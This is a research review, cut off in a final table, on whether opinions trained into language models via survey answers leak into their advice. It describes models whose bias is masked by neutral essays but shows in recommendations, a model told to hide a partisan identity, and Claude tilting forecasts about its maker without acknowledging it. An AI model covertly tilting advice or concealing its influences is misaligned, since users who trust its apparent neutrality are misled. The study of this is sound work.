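# Whether opinions trained into a language model through survey answers show up in its advice

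## Survey training, opinions and advice

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from very large amounts of text and then go through further training that shapes how they answer. One round of this later training can consist only of survey questions. A developer takes questions like those pollsters ask the public, picks an answer to each, and trains the model to give it. But users seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a survey. They ask for help with a letter, a purchase or a decision, and it is an open question whether the opinions in the survey answers carry over into that help.

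Suppose a developer trains a model to pick "strongly support" whenever a survey asks about a carbon tax, a charge on fuels based on the carbon dioxide they emit. When later asked for an essay on the tax, the model sets out the economists' case for it and the burden on people who drive long distances, and gives no verdict, so the training seems to have changed nothing. Then a user who doesn't know about the training asks which of two candidates for the state legislature to vote for. She says she cares about schools and bus services and pastes in both platforms. The candidates differ little on those issues, but one supports a carbon tax and the other opposes it. Another user can't decide between a petrol estate car and an electric hatchback. If the model now favours the pro-tax candidate or the electric car more often than it did before the training, the survey training has affected its advice,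 and neither user can tell.

### How survey training works

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its numerical weights to make the desired outputs more probable. In survey-answer fine-tuning, each example pairs a survey or forced-choice question (one where the respondent must pick from a fixed list of answers) with the answer the model should give.

Pollsters like fixed lists of answers because open-ended replies are hard to analyse, and the same format suits language models. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. So a researcher can print a question with its options lettered A to D, end the prompt with "Answer:", and see what probability the model gives each letter. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language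 Models Reflect?*, did this for nine models. They set aside the option of refusing to answer, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one, and called the result the model's opinion distribution. They also warned that "LM opinions" was shorthand, and that they did not think of the models as having opinions of their own. Similarly, a model's "stance" is a pattern in its outputs, a consistent lean towards one side of a question on which people differ, whatever may or may not lie behind it.

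Training changes those letter probabilities by means of a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target and that the training procedure pushes down. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses the standard cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ P(v|x) log Q(v|x)

x is the question, and v runs over the answer letters. P(v|x) is letter v's share in the target, and Q(v|x) is the model's probability for that letter. The full loss is the sum of the losses for all the questions in the training set.

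One of Jo's sample questions, from the Pew Research Center, asks how high a priority the federal government should give to more spending on education. Of the people Pew asked, 53.8% chose A, a top priority; 34.0% chose B, important but not a top priority; 8.2% chose C, a lower priority; and 3.9% chose D, should not be done. A model that gives each letter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.38 on this question (with natural logarithms). A model that gives A 0.90, B 0.06, C 0.03 and D 0.01 has a higher loss, about 1.48, even though it favors the most popular answer, because it gives so little probability to B, which about a third of people chose. The lowest possible loss is about 1.03, which a model reaches only by matching the public's shares exactly.

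The carbon-tax training uses the same formula, but all of P is on the letter for "strongly support", so the sum reduces to one term, −log Q(A). That term is 1.39 when the model gives the letter a probability of 0.25, 0.11 at 0.90, and 0.01 at 0.99. Each training step pushes a letter's score in proportion to P − Q. If the four letters start with equal probabilities, "strongly support" gets an upward push of 0.75 and each of the others gets a downward push of 0.25. The calculation doesn't involve essays, candidates or cars, but it changes the same weights the model uses to write everything else.

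A target that puts all the probability on one answer is called one-hot. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared training on one-hot targets with training on the full spread of answers. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount the model cannot affect, so both push the model the same way. The results were scored by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the ordered answers, to turn the model's distribution into the public's, so lower is better. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the distance was 0.173 with prompting alone, 0.163 after one-hot training and 0.106 after training on the full spread. One-hot targets are therefore a poor choice for representing public opinion, but they are the obvious choice for a developer who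 wants to train in a stance, because they pull the model towards a single answer on every question.

### Why anyone would do this

Researchers train language models on survey answers mostly to predict polls. Surveys are slow and expensive, and a model that could predict the answers would let researchers test a questionnaire, or find out which groups they need to sample more heavily, before paying for the full survey. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a current system. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, to take a respondent's profile and a question and return a one-line prediction without reasoning first.

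Much of this work uses two datasets, OpinionQA and SubPOP. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls in Pew's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 questions (Jo gives 1,506) on subjects from guns to personal relationships, with answers broken down for 60 groups of Americans. Suh and colleagues worked with a subset of about 500 contentious questions but found it too small to train on, so they put together SubPOP, which has 3,362 questions. The 3,229 training questions come from other rounds of the Pew panel, and the 133 test questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. SubPOP breaks answers down for 22 groups, by traits such as region, income, party and religion, which gives about 70,000 pairs of a group and its distribution of answers.

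OpinionQA began as a way to measure models. Santurkar and colleagues asked developers to use it as a probe and not to optimise for it indiscriminately.

It is not clear that a model trained on SubPOP acquires a stance. Each training prompt names a group ("lives in the South", say) and the target is that group's spread of answers, so the model learns to answer as whoever the prompt describes. To check this, Suh and colleagues changed the education level named in the prompt, and the predictions shifted in roughly the way that real answers differ between people of different education. This is closer to skill at mimicry than to a leaning of the model's own. The carbon-tax model, by contrast, answers "strongly support" no matter whom it is supposed to be. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) takes an approach between these two, training models on survey responses to reproduce the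 stance of one respondent or one political party on questions such as whether the government should spend more on renewable energy. Only the reward for matching their answers ties the model to that person or party.

Some developers want to change a model's own lean, and training on survey answers is only one way to do that. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-14B for treating matched left-wing and right-wing subjects evenly in its written answers. The model's score on their measure of even rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. A developer with other aims could use the same method to make a model less even-handed.

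### Stating an opinion and giving help

A model expresses a stance explicitly when it states the stance in response to someone asking for its opinion, as in an essay on whether the carbon tax is a good idea. It expresses a stance implicitly when the stance shows only in what the model recommends, ranks, stresses or leaves out while helping a user with something else.

AI companies work hard to limit the opinions their assistants express explicitly. The result can be called the neutrality norm, the assistants' trained habit of declining to take sides on contested questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens by stating that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten the standing instructions for its model Claude to tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions, and had also trained Claude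 not to sway users on high-stakes political questions. One character trait Anthropic has used in that training says that the model's role is to inform people and that it should not push them to change their views.

The norm makes a balanced essay hard to interpret. The survey training may have left no stance behind, or it may have left one that the model's earlier habit of neutrality hides whenever the subject is plainly political. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes the same problem with questionnaires: most assistants, asked directly about abortion, reply with some version of "I don't hold personal opinions", and a test that records this reply will score the model as neutral. Forcing a choice gets past the stock reply, but it creates a situation that rarely comes up in real use.

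OpenAI's test of political bias separates the two routes in much the same way. Its graders mark a response down for "personal political expression" when the model presents a political opinion as its own. They separately mark it down for "asymmetric coverage" when it stresses one perspective or omits others, although several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one side. A response can have this second fault even if every fact in it is correct.

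Phan and colleagues say a model has covert political bias when it takes no open position but treats comparable subjects unevenly. For example, a writer can report that a speech was well received although it contained several controversial claims, and swapping the two halves of that sentence changes the impression but not the information. An essay used as a check may therefore lean without stating a view, so it counts as neutral only if it gives no verdict and is also even in its emphasis and framing. Phan and colleagues add that a strong stance is not automatically a bias, since someone who hates cats isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally.

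### Four possible outcomes

After the carbon-tax training the essay may or may not shift, and the advice may or may not shift with it.

| | Advice does not shift | Advice shifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Essay does not shift** | The model has learned to answer survey questions and little more | The stance shows only in what the model recommends |
| **Essay shifts** | The model argues for the tax when asked, but helps users as it did before | The model argues for the tax and also favours the pro-tax candidate |

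If both the essay and the advice shift, the problem is at least easy to find, since anyone who asks the model about the carbon tax will learn where it leans and can discount its advice. A shift in the essay alone would matter to people who read model-written essays but wouldn't change the advice the voter and the car buyer get. If neither shifts, the training has affected only answers in the survey format. That is plausible because the training is so narrow, and Jo saw no discernible change in a small model's free-form replies after training on answer letters, though none of the prompts asked for advice.

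Survey training would be troubling if it shifted a model's advice but left its essays neutral. A developer who checked the model by asking for its views would pass it as safe. A user who asked the model, as a precaution, what it thinks about carbon taxes would get an even-handed answer and trust its recommendation more as a result. Testing for this would require training a model on survey answers, confirming that its essays stay neutral, and then measuring its advice. No published study appears to have done all three.

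### A trained tilt and advice that fits the user

A lopsided recommendation is often just good advice. If the car buyer says that he wants to cut his emissions as far as he can, the model ought to recommend the electric hatchback nearly every time. So how often the model recommends the electric car tells us little by itself. What matters is the recommendation shift: the change in how often the model recommends an option that is caused by training a stance into it. It is the difference between two rates, one from the trained model and one from the same model before the training, on the same request:

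shift = (rate after training) − (rate before training)

Suppose the buyer mentions only price and boot space. If the original model picks the electric car in 50 of 100 runs and the trained model picks it in 65, the shift is 15 percentage points, and the buyer's requests don't explain it. If he says he wants low emissions and both models pick the electric car in 97 of 100 runs, the shift is zero, even though the advice looks one-sided.

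Researchers can measure the shift without deciding which car is better, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But the measurement does not show whether the new advice is worse than the old. The original model may have had a lean of its own, and training like that of Phan and colleagues is supposed to change what a model writes. Judging whether the advice is worse requires looking at what the user wanted. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) use the title term for cases where a model's own values pull its answer away from what the user has asked for or evidently wants. They call the leakage covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would believe the answer to be unbiased. In one of their tests, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the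 company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. The company's name should not have affected the forecast the user wanted.

The easier case is a user who states her preferences. The voter in the opening case said that she cared about schools and buses, so a recommendation based on the carbon tax fails by her own criteria. Had she not said what she cared about, the model would have had to ask, lay out the differences, or guess. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and the new version addresses such guesses. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that objectivity remains a default and that users may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses they would like it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the document's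 warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". In the carbon-tax case, that judgment would come from survey answers a developer chose before the voter opened the chat, rather than from a considered view about her.

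## How a trained answer could reach advice, or fail to

In the carbon-tax training, the loss goes down whenever the letter for "strongly support" becomes more probable. Many different changes to a model's weights would have that effect. Only some of these would also change the advice the model gives the voter and the car buyer, and the loss could be the same whether or not the advice changes.

Four possibilities are worth keeping apart, because they predict different behaviour outside the survey.

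| What the training changes | Survey answers | Essays | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Format learning:** the model learns only which letter to print | Shift as trained | No change | No change |
| **Shared valuation:** an internal valuation shifts, and both survey answers and recommendations draw on it | Shift, also on new questions about the same value | Shift towards the trained side | Shifts towards the trained side |
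| **Masked valuation:** the valuation shifts, but the neutrality norm hides it in essays | Shift, also on new questions about the same value | Stay neutral | Shifts towards the trained side, because the user needs a pick |
| **Loosened neutrality:** the model learns to voice opinions at all | Shift as trained, and erratically on other subjects | More verdicts, on no consistent side | More outright recommendations, on no consistent side |

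A "valuation" here is any internal quantity that rises and falls with how favourably the model treats an option. It needn't involve feelings.

### From survey letters to a general lean

In format learning, the model learns to match survey questions with answers, but uses the match only when a list of options comes first. This differs from always printing A, which a developer can prevent by shuffling the options. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a somewhat similar split. It compared the letter that a model rates most probable with the answer it then writes, and found that the two may not match, especially in models with heavy conversational or safety training. This is partly because a model may open with "Sure", or refuse, and then its first token reveals little about its answer. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) warns of the same mismatch in models that stand in for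 survey respondents. Jo also explains the lack of change in free-form replies roughly as format learning, although Jo trained on the public's full spread of answers, which contains no one-sided stance to carry over.

One-sided training gave different results in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026). For each cultural value, the researchers trained separate copies of a model towards the two sides, using two-option questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training, yet the copies of Llama-3.1 picked the trained side on 99% of them. The researchers then removed the options and asked the models to explain their view in a few sentences. The training had included no answers of that kind, but the average position moved from 4.00 to 6.09 on a seven-point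 scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is wholly on the trained side.

So a lean can survive a change of subject and a change of format, and format learning can't fully explain the results of that experiment. But the prompt told the model that it was answering a questionnaire and asked for its own view, so the written answers show explicit expression of opinion rather than advice. Format also still affected the answers. When Dierking and colleagues instructed the models, late in training, to take the opposite side, the models still picked the trained option on almost every two-option question, while their written answers leaned, on average, towards the side in the instruction. Answers given as option letters can therefore exaggerate how thoroughly training has changed a model.

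Training on narrow choices could affect other behavior because a single general change may be the easiest way to fit all the examples. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for such a change in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, after training it to consistently choose either risky or safe options. They compared its activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads, with and without the trained addition. The training had added very nearly the same direction everywhere, even while the model read an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they translated the direction for the safe-trained model into words, the closest matches included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a fixed vector by hand, with no other fine-tuning, worked about as well as the original training.

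They hypothesize that the original model already represents the general concept, that many of its circuits use this representation, and that training shifts it. Political opinion might work similarly. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites probing work in which political perspective corresponds to roughly linear directions inside models. Carbon-tax training could then shift the model slightly towards climate policy in every conversation, including one about hatchbacks. This is an extrapolation. The out-of-format test for the risk-trained models was whether they identified themselves as risky or safe, and a model could pass it without giving riskier advice.

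### Neutrality as a mask

A shift in a shared valuation would show in essays unless the neutrality norm hid it. Training a model to write neutrally about politics may leave the valuation itself unchanged. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals can hide preferences the model still has.

A model can write neutral text and still make tilted decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to answer political propositions as a Democrat or a Republican, but to keep its reasoning neutral and never mention the identity. The model never mentioned it, yet the identity shifted its agree-or-disagree answers at least as much as it did without the instruction to hide it. This is only an analogy for trained opinions, because the stance came from a prompt and the model was explicitly told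 to conceal it. Something similar can happen without such an order. In the AI-bubble test, Betley and colleagues found that when Claude gave tilted forecasts, it often mentioned a possible conflict of interest without acknowledging that it had affected the forecast.

Advice can reveal a masked valuation because the user needs an answer. An essay on the carbon tax can be good without reaching a verdict, but a reply to the car buyer is useless if it declines to compare the cars. The voter's request is a less certain case because it is plainly political, so the norm may well lead the model to describe both platforms without recommending either. If masking works as described, a masked valuation should show up more readily in requests that don't look political, such as the car buyer's.

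The same training might also weaken the model's neutrality, because every training example rewards it for giving an opinion where an assistant would normally decline. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained models to name favourite teams, saw their political answers change with no clear partisan direction, and suggested that they may have learned "to express opinions at all". A developer who looked at only one trained model could mistake this willingness to give opinions for a stance. Comparing opposed models, two copies trained on opposite answers to the same questions, would show the difference. The copies should move apart if the training has shifted a valuation, but change in much the same way if it has only made them less neutral.

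Masking therefore requires training that changes the valuation without weakening the neutrality norm. Whether fine-tuning on survey answers can do this is an empirical question. It could plausibly be too weak to change the valuation, or so broad that it also weakens the norm.

### A preference vector inside models

All this talk of a shared valuation assumes that models have something of the kind. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went looking for it in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model two tasks at a time, drawn from a pool of 6,000 that ran from maths problems to harmful requests, and had it choose which one to carry out. From the choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the task wins its comparisons. They then fitted a linear probe to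 predict the utilities from the model's activations at the end of each task's prompt:

predicted utility = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, and w, which they called the preference vector, is a list of weights, one for each activation. On tasks that were not used to fit the probe, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

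A probe can predict choices from something that doesn't cause them, so Gilg and colleagues also tried steering. While Gemma processed a pair of tasks, they added the vector to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's. Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time at the strongest negative setting and about 99% of the time at the strongest positive one. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

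The steering effect didn't carry over to Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. In a small pilot, steering at a similar strength changed Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, and much stronger steering changed them by no more than 17. Gemma doesn't seem to depend on the vector either, since 98–99% of its choices stayed the same when the researchers completely removed that direction from the activations. The vector can change choices, but the valuation evidently can also affect them in other ways. A survey-trained stance might do so too, in which case a monitor that tracked only this vector would miss it.

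They did test the vector beyond pairs of tasks. Steering along it changed the tone and willingness of Gemma's open-ended replies, raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and altered how often it flagged ethical problems in text it was reading. The shared-valuation account requires a single direction like this one, which affects both choices and free writing. They also turned OpinionQA items into first-person political claims and scored them with the vector while the model played a Democrat or a Republican. On Qwen, changing the party reversed which side's claims scored higher. On Gemma, the gap between the two sides was large for the Democrat and close to zero for the Republican.

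None of these tests involved recommending something to a user. In the pairwise choices, the model chose which task it would carry out itself, and a model that reliably picks stories over algebra might still give a student sound advice on which course to take. A limitation that matters more for survey training is that most of the study's personas came from prompts, while fine-tuning changes the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadistic character, the vector from the ordinary assistant was almost useless for predicting the new character's preferences (a correlation of −0.10). But on a smaller Llama model with milder characters trained into its weights, a probe from the original model did transfer. So it is unclear whether fine-tuning shifts an existing valuation or builds a partly separate one.

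### Where the pull would show

Suppose that a stance does reach advice. A toy formula, with invented numbers, gives an idea of which users would notice. The model must recommend either A or B:

P(recommend A) = σ(f + k·s)

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The term f is how much better A fits the user than B does, with 0 for a tie. The stance s is +1 if it favours A, −1 if it favours B, and 0 if there is none. The weight k is how strongly the stance affects advice on this kind of request.

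Suppose k·s is 0.4 and A is the electric hatchback. The training multiplies the odds of recommending A by e^0.4, or about 1.5, for every buyer, but a stance of this size changes the probability mainly when the buyer's needs favour neither car strongly. If the two cars meet those needs equally well, f is 0, and the chance of recommending A rises from 50% to 60%. For a buyer who wants low emissions above all, f might be 3, and the chance rises only from 95% to 97%. For a buyer who needs to tow a caravan across the Highlands, f might be −3, and the chance rises from 5% to 7%.

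The formula has a relative in the theory of training. Dierking and colleagues set out the standard result for reward training that penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour. For two possible answers, the ideal outcome is

log-odds after training = log-odds before + β × (difference in reward)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The original lean plays the part of f, and the reward term plays the part of k·s. In their runs with a small β, copies trained towards opposite sides of a value often ended up on the same side, the one that the original model had favoured. That is what a small pull against a large f would produce, although those models gave so little probability to either answer that the result is shaky. Survey-answer fine-tuning with one-hot targets has no such penalty built in, so on the trained questions the pull can keep growing. How much of it reaches a question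 about cars is something only measurement can settle.

Masking fits into the same arithmetic if essays get a third option, "no verdict". Suppose A scores f + k·s, B scores 0 and "no verdict" scores 6, and each outcome's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. With f at 0, the same stance of 0.4 raises the share of essays that favor A from 0.25% to 0.37%, so someone who read a hundred essays would most likely find none that favor A. Without the third option, which a request for a recommendation more or less removes, the split is 60 to 40 again. Loosened neutrality lowers the score for "no verdict" while s stays at 0, which produces more verdicts for both sides.

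The percentages apply only if the model samples its answers at random according to their probabilities. If it always gives the more probable recommendation, its advice changes from the petrol car to the electric one for every buyer with f between −0.4 and 0, and stays the same for everyone else. A test result averaged over many users can also hide larger shifts for some of them. If one buyer in ten is evenly balanced and the other nine have f at 3, the average shift is a little over 2 percentage points, but the shift for the balanced buyer is 10.

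## Experiments that train models on opinion and value surveys

Researchers who train models on survey answers usually want to predict or represent people, and they look only briefly at what else the training changed. None of the experiments below tested advice to a user. They differ in whether the training favours one side, what the model has to write during training, and how closely anyone examined its writing afterwards.

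### Learning a population's mix of answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Real assemblies are groups of ordinary people chosen by lot to settle contentious questions. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and home state, and made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. A large model, Llama-3.3-70B, then played each citizen and voted for one of two outcomes. The outcomes in their wider collection range from receiving a kayak to the United States adopting a national carbon tax. If four of the six citizens preferred outcome A, the target probability for A was 4/6, or 0.67.

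The instructions to the simulated citizens told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. This probably moved the assembly's average to the right of where even-handed instructions would have put it.

The model they trained was Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,196 questions that it had to answer with only "A" or "B". In simplified form, the loss was

loss = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B) + Σ‖h − h₀‖²

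Here p is the assembly's share of votes for A, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities for the two letters. The last term uses a separate set of ordinary instructions and sums, over the model's layers, the squared differences between the trained model's activations (h) and the original model's (h₀). The first two terms pull the model towards the assembly's preferences on survey questions, and the last penalises it for processing everyday requests differently from the original. That is sensible for preserving the model's general abilities, but it also works against survey training changing the model's advice. If this model's advice turned out not to have changed, the penalty might be the reason.

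On 2,550 held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These questions were new pairings of the 373 outcomes used in training, where each outcome had appeared in about 55 comparisons on average. The model could not have memorised the answers, but it could do well by learning a rough score for each outcome and comparing scores. This is some evidence that the model assigns values to outcomes, but only to outcomes from its training and only when choosing between two options.

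Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often a model's answers to open-ended questions agreed with its choices between A and B. One question was which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The model gave the answer that its choices ranked highest 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards, which they took as a sign that it still used its underlying preferences. If training had changed those preferences without changing the open-ended answers, agreement should have fallen further. But that holds only if training changed how the model ranked the options in these questions, and training on votes about carbon taxes and kayaks need not change how it ranks paintings. The questions were also about what the model itself would do, rather than what a user should do.

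Jo used real survey data and a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B, with about one billion weights. Jo split the 1,506 Pew questions at random, using 70% for training and 15% for the final test. The mean Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on the test questions afterwards.

Much of that improvement may have come from making an overconfident model less sure of its answers rather than from changing its opinions. Jo also tried adjusting the original model's temperature, which makes all its probabilities more even or more extreme without changing which answer is most likely. Using one temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, achieving a little over half of the gain from fine-tuning.

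The same doubt applies to Jo's test of transfer between subjects, which used a larger set of Pew questions on eight topics. With one exception, training on any topic brought the model's answers closer to the public's on the others. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, so the model may have learned something about how opinions go together. But less extreme probabilities would produce some of the general improvement on any topic.

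To see whether the training had affected the model's ordinary replies, Jo asked the original and trained models eight free-form questions and collected 100 replies to each. Two were political: "What are your thoughts on the death penalty?" and "What do you think about universal healthcare?" The others included a greeting, a question about the capital of France and a request for a joke. Jo read the replies for general trends and found no discernible change.

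Reading the replies for trends would catch strong advocacy, but it could easily miss a modest lean. Suppose 50 of 100 replies from the original model favoured universal healthcare, compared with 65 of 100 from the trained model. The standard error of that 15-point difference is about 7 percentage points, so even a careful count would only just detect it.

The Pew training had a clearer side effect on other multiple-choice questions. Afterward, the model did worse on almost all of the 15 topics that Jo showed from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training on answer letters hurt performance on other tasks that use them but apparently didn't affect prose, as one would expect if the model had mostly learned a format.

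### Surveys of cultural values

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about family, religion, trust and politics. A typical question asks how important family is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 4. Researchers often use the survey to make models less Western in outlook. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked whether training on the survey affects anything besides a model's survey answers. For each of ten linguistic and cultural groups, including Arabic, Korean and Turkish, they trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on or off. They then had the models judge whether texts were offensive by the standards of a given culture, using 68,607 texts from 59 datasets.

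If the survey had taught the models values they could apply, the Korean adapter should have become good at judging Korean texts. The average score on the task fell from 30.0 to 28.0 out of 100 for the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 23.8 to 27.2 for the version without assistant training. But both versions also produced fewer unusable replies, such as nonsense or answers that ignored the question. The assistant version's share of these fell from 21% to 11%. Adilazuarda and colleagues concluded that survey training had made the models better at following instructions without necessarily improving their grasp of cultural values.

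They also measured whether each adapter suited its own culture. For each culture, they divided the score of its own adapter by the score of the best of the ten adapters on the same texts, and then averaged the ten ratios:

distinctiveness = average of (own adapter's score ÷ best adapter's score)

The Llama assistant scored 0.76, so for many cultures an adapter trained on a different culture did noticeably better than the culture's own. Adding short scenarios about social norms to the training data raised this figure to 0.89 and the score on the offensiveness task by about 11 points. Two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, changed little on either measure. Ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1.0 on the first measure, so a high score doesn't prove that the adapters differ, although a low one does show that they don't match their cultures.

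The models wrote these judgements as free text, so the test is closer to practical use than another questionnaire would be, but it is still a classification task with an expected answer. A model could judge offensiveness by Turkish standards and still give Turkish users the same career advice as everyone else, or it could adapt its career advice but not its judgements of offensiveness.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) looked at what happens to disagreement within a country. The training set contained 100,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries, with a short description of each respondent's background and values. The test used six new questions. The most accurate model was Tulu 3 70B, trained with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two answers and makes it favour one. Its accuracy in predicting individual answers rose from 49.7% to 57.9%. Always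 giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%.

As accuracy rose, the answers became more uniform. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of real people's answers, so 1 means the model's answers varied as much as real people's and 0 means they didn't vary at all. The ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50 overall. After training, it was 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for rich Western democracies. Sampling at a higher temperature barely changed the overall ratio.

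This probably happens because a model rewarded for guessing each person's answer does best by giving the most common answer among similar people. The experiment shows that output can be one-sided even when the training data isn't, so a developer who trains on answers from a real, divided population could still end up with a model that gives the same answer for nearly all Nigerians. But Ziaei tested only survey answers that the model gave while playing a described respondent, so the experiment doesn't show whether Nigerian users asking for help would get equally uniform recommendations.

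### Training towards one side

The carbon-tax training deliberately pushes a model in one direction. The closest experiment using real political survey questions is a side study by Dierking and colleagues. They searched 124 rounds of the Pew panel and found 719 political questions on which majorities of over 65% of very liberal Democrats and of very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. They used 345 of these to train two models, one towards each group's answers, and kept the other 374 for testing.

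The untrained model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the test questions. After training, the liberal and conservative copies gave their own group's answer 93% of the time on average. Even if the liberal copy did this on every question, the conservative copy must have given conservative answers at least 86% of the time, compared with 18% for the original model. One-sided survey training can therefore reverse a strong political lean, including on questions the model has not seen. The researchers measured this using the probabilities of the answer letters and did not collect written replies from the two copies.

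The main experiment, on everyday values, did collect written replies, and the lean carried over into them. Each copy had only 219 to 254 training questions. After 48 training steps, each on one question, the replies already averaged 5.54 on the seven-point scale, having made about three-quarters of their eventual shift.

The training also changed how well the models took on another point of view. When Dierking and colleagues told the trained models to write from the trained side, the replies scored 6.59 out of 7 for following the instruction. Replies from the opposing side scored 5.12. Before training, the average for both sides was 6.28. Advice often depends on taking on the user's point of view. If training weakens the models' response to users' stated wishes in the same way, the voter who cares about buses may get a slightly worse answer whenever her priorities go against the trained side.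 However, the researchers explicitly told the models to adopt a viewpoint, and a user describing her needs may have a different effect.

Terry's experiment tested whether training a model on answers about sports can shift its political opinions by association alone. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly large open model, on answers to one question: "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy learned 98 answers from coastal states, and the other learned 99 from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative, then asked both to rate nine political items from 0 to 9.

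Both copies changed in similar ways. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine items, while the trained copies spread theirs widely. The original gave US Immigration and Customs Enforcement a 5, and both copies often gave it a 0. Both supported gun rights more than the original did, which looks conservative, but they also supported abortion.

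When Terry asked the copies to explain their more extreme ratings, the replies were often inconsistent. After giving gay marriage 1 out of 9, the southern copy sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it had meant 9, and sometimes argued that marriage equality was a basic right. Terry suggested that the training may have weakened the neutrality norm, but it may simply have damaged the model's ability to give consistent answers. Either effect would make advice less reliable without shifting it in a predictable direction.

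This is weak evidence against the carbon-tax worry, because the training data contained no political opinions. The model would have had to connect Clemson football with the South, the South with conservatism, and conservatism with a view on abortion, whereas carbon-tax training data mentions the policy directly. But without the coastal copy for comparison, someone could have read the southern copy's stronger support for gun rights as the conservative drift that Terry predicted.

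### Partisan text and policy recommendations

Training on partisan writing has a more obvious effect. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) compared released models with two experimental ones, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, each trained on text with the matching political bias. Rozado asked the models for US policy recommendations on subjects such as Social Security, immigration and criminal justice, and another model, gpt-4o-mini, labelled each one left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Most recommendations from the two experimental models matched the political bias of their training text.

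The judge model, gpt-4o-mini, may misplace the political centre. If it rates moderate left-wing proposals as centrist, it will misplace both models. But this error can't easily explain why the two came out on opposite sides, which is the result that matters here.

Rozado found the same lean with other measures. One was how often each model used two-word phrases that members of one party in Congress use much more than members of the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. Leftwing GPT used far more of the Democratic phrases, while Rightwing GPT favoured the Republican ones only slightly. Rozado suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. Each model's tone when writing about public figures and its results on three political orientation tests also matched its political side.

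The models expressed the political lean they were trained to have in their word choice and tone as well as in direct answers, but a political quiz would have been enough to detect it.

Asking a model for a policy recommendation also only partly tests how it gives personal advice. The request is openly political, and there is no user whose circumstances favour one option over another. A model could recommend a higher national minimum wage and still give a café owner sound advice on what to pay her staff.

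### Why the results differ

The experiments with the clearest evidence on written replies differ in several respects at once.

| | What the model learned to write | Amount of training data | One side only? | Written replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
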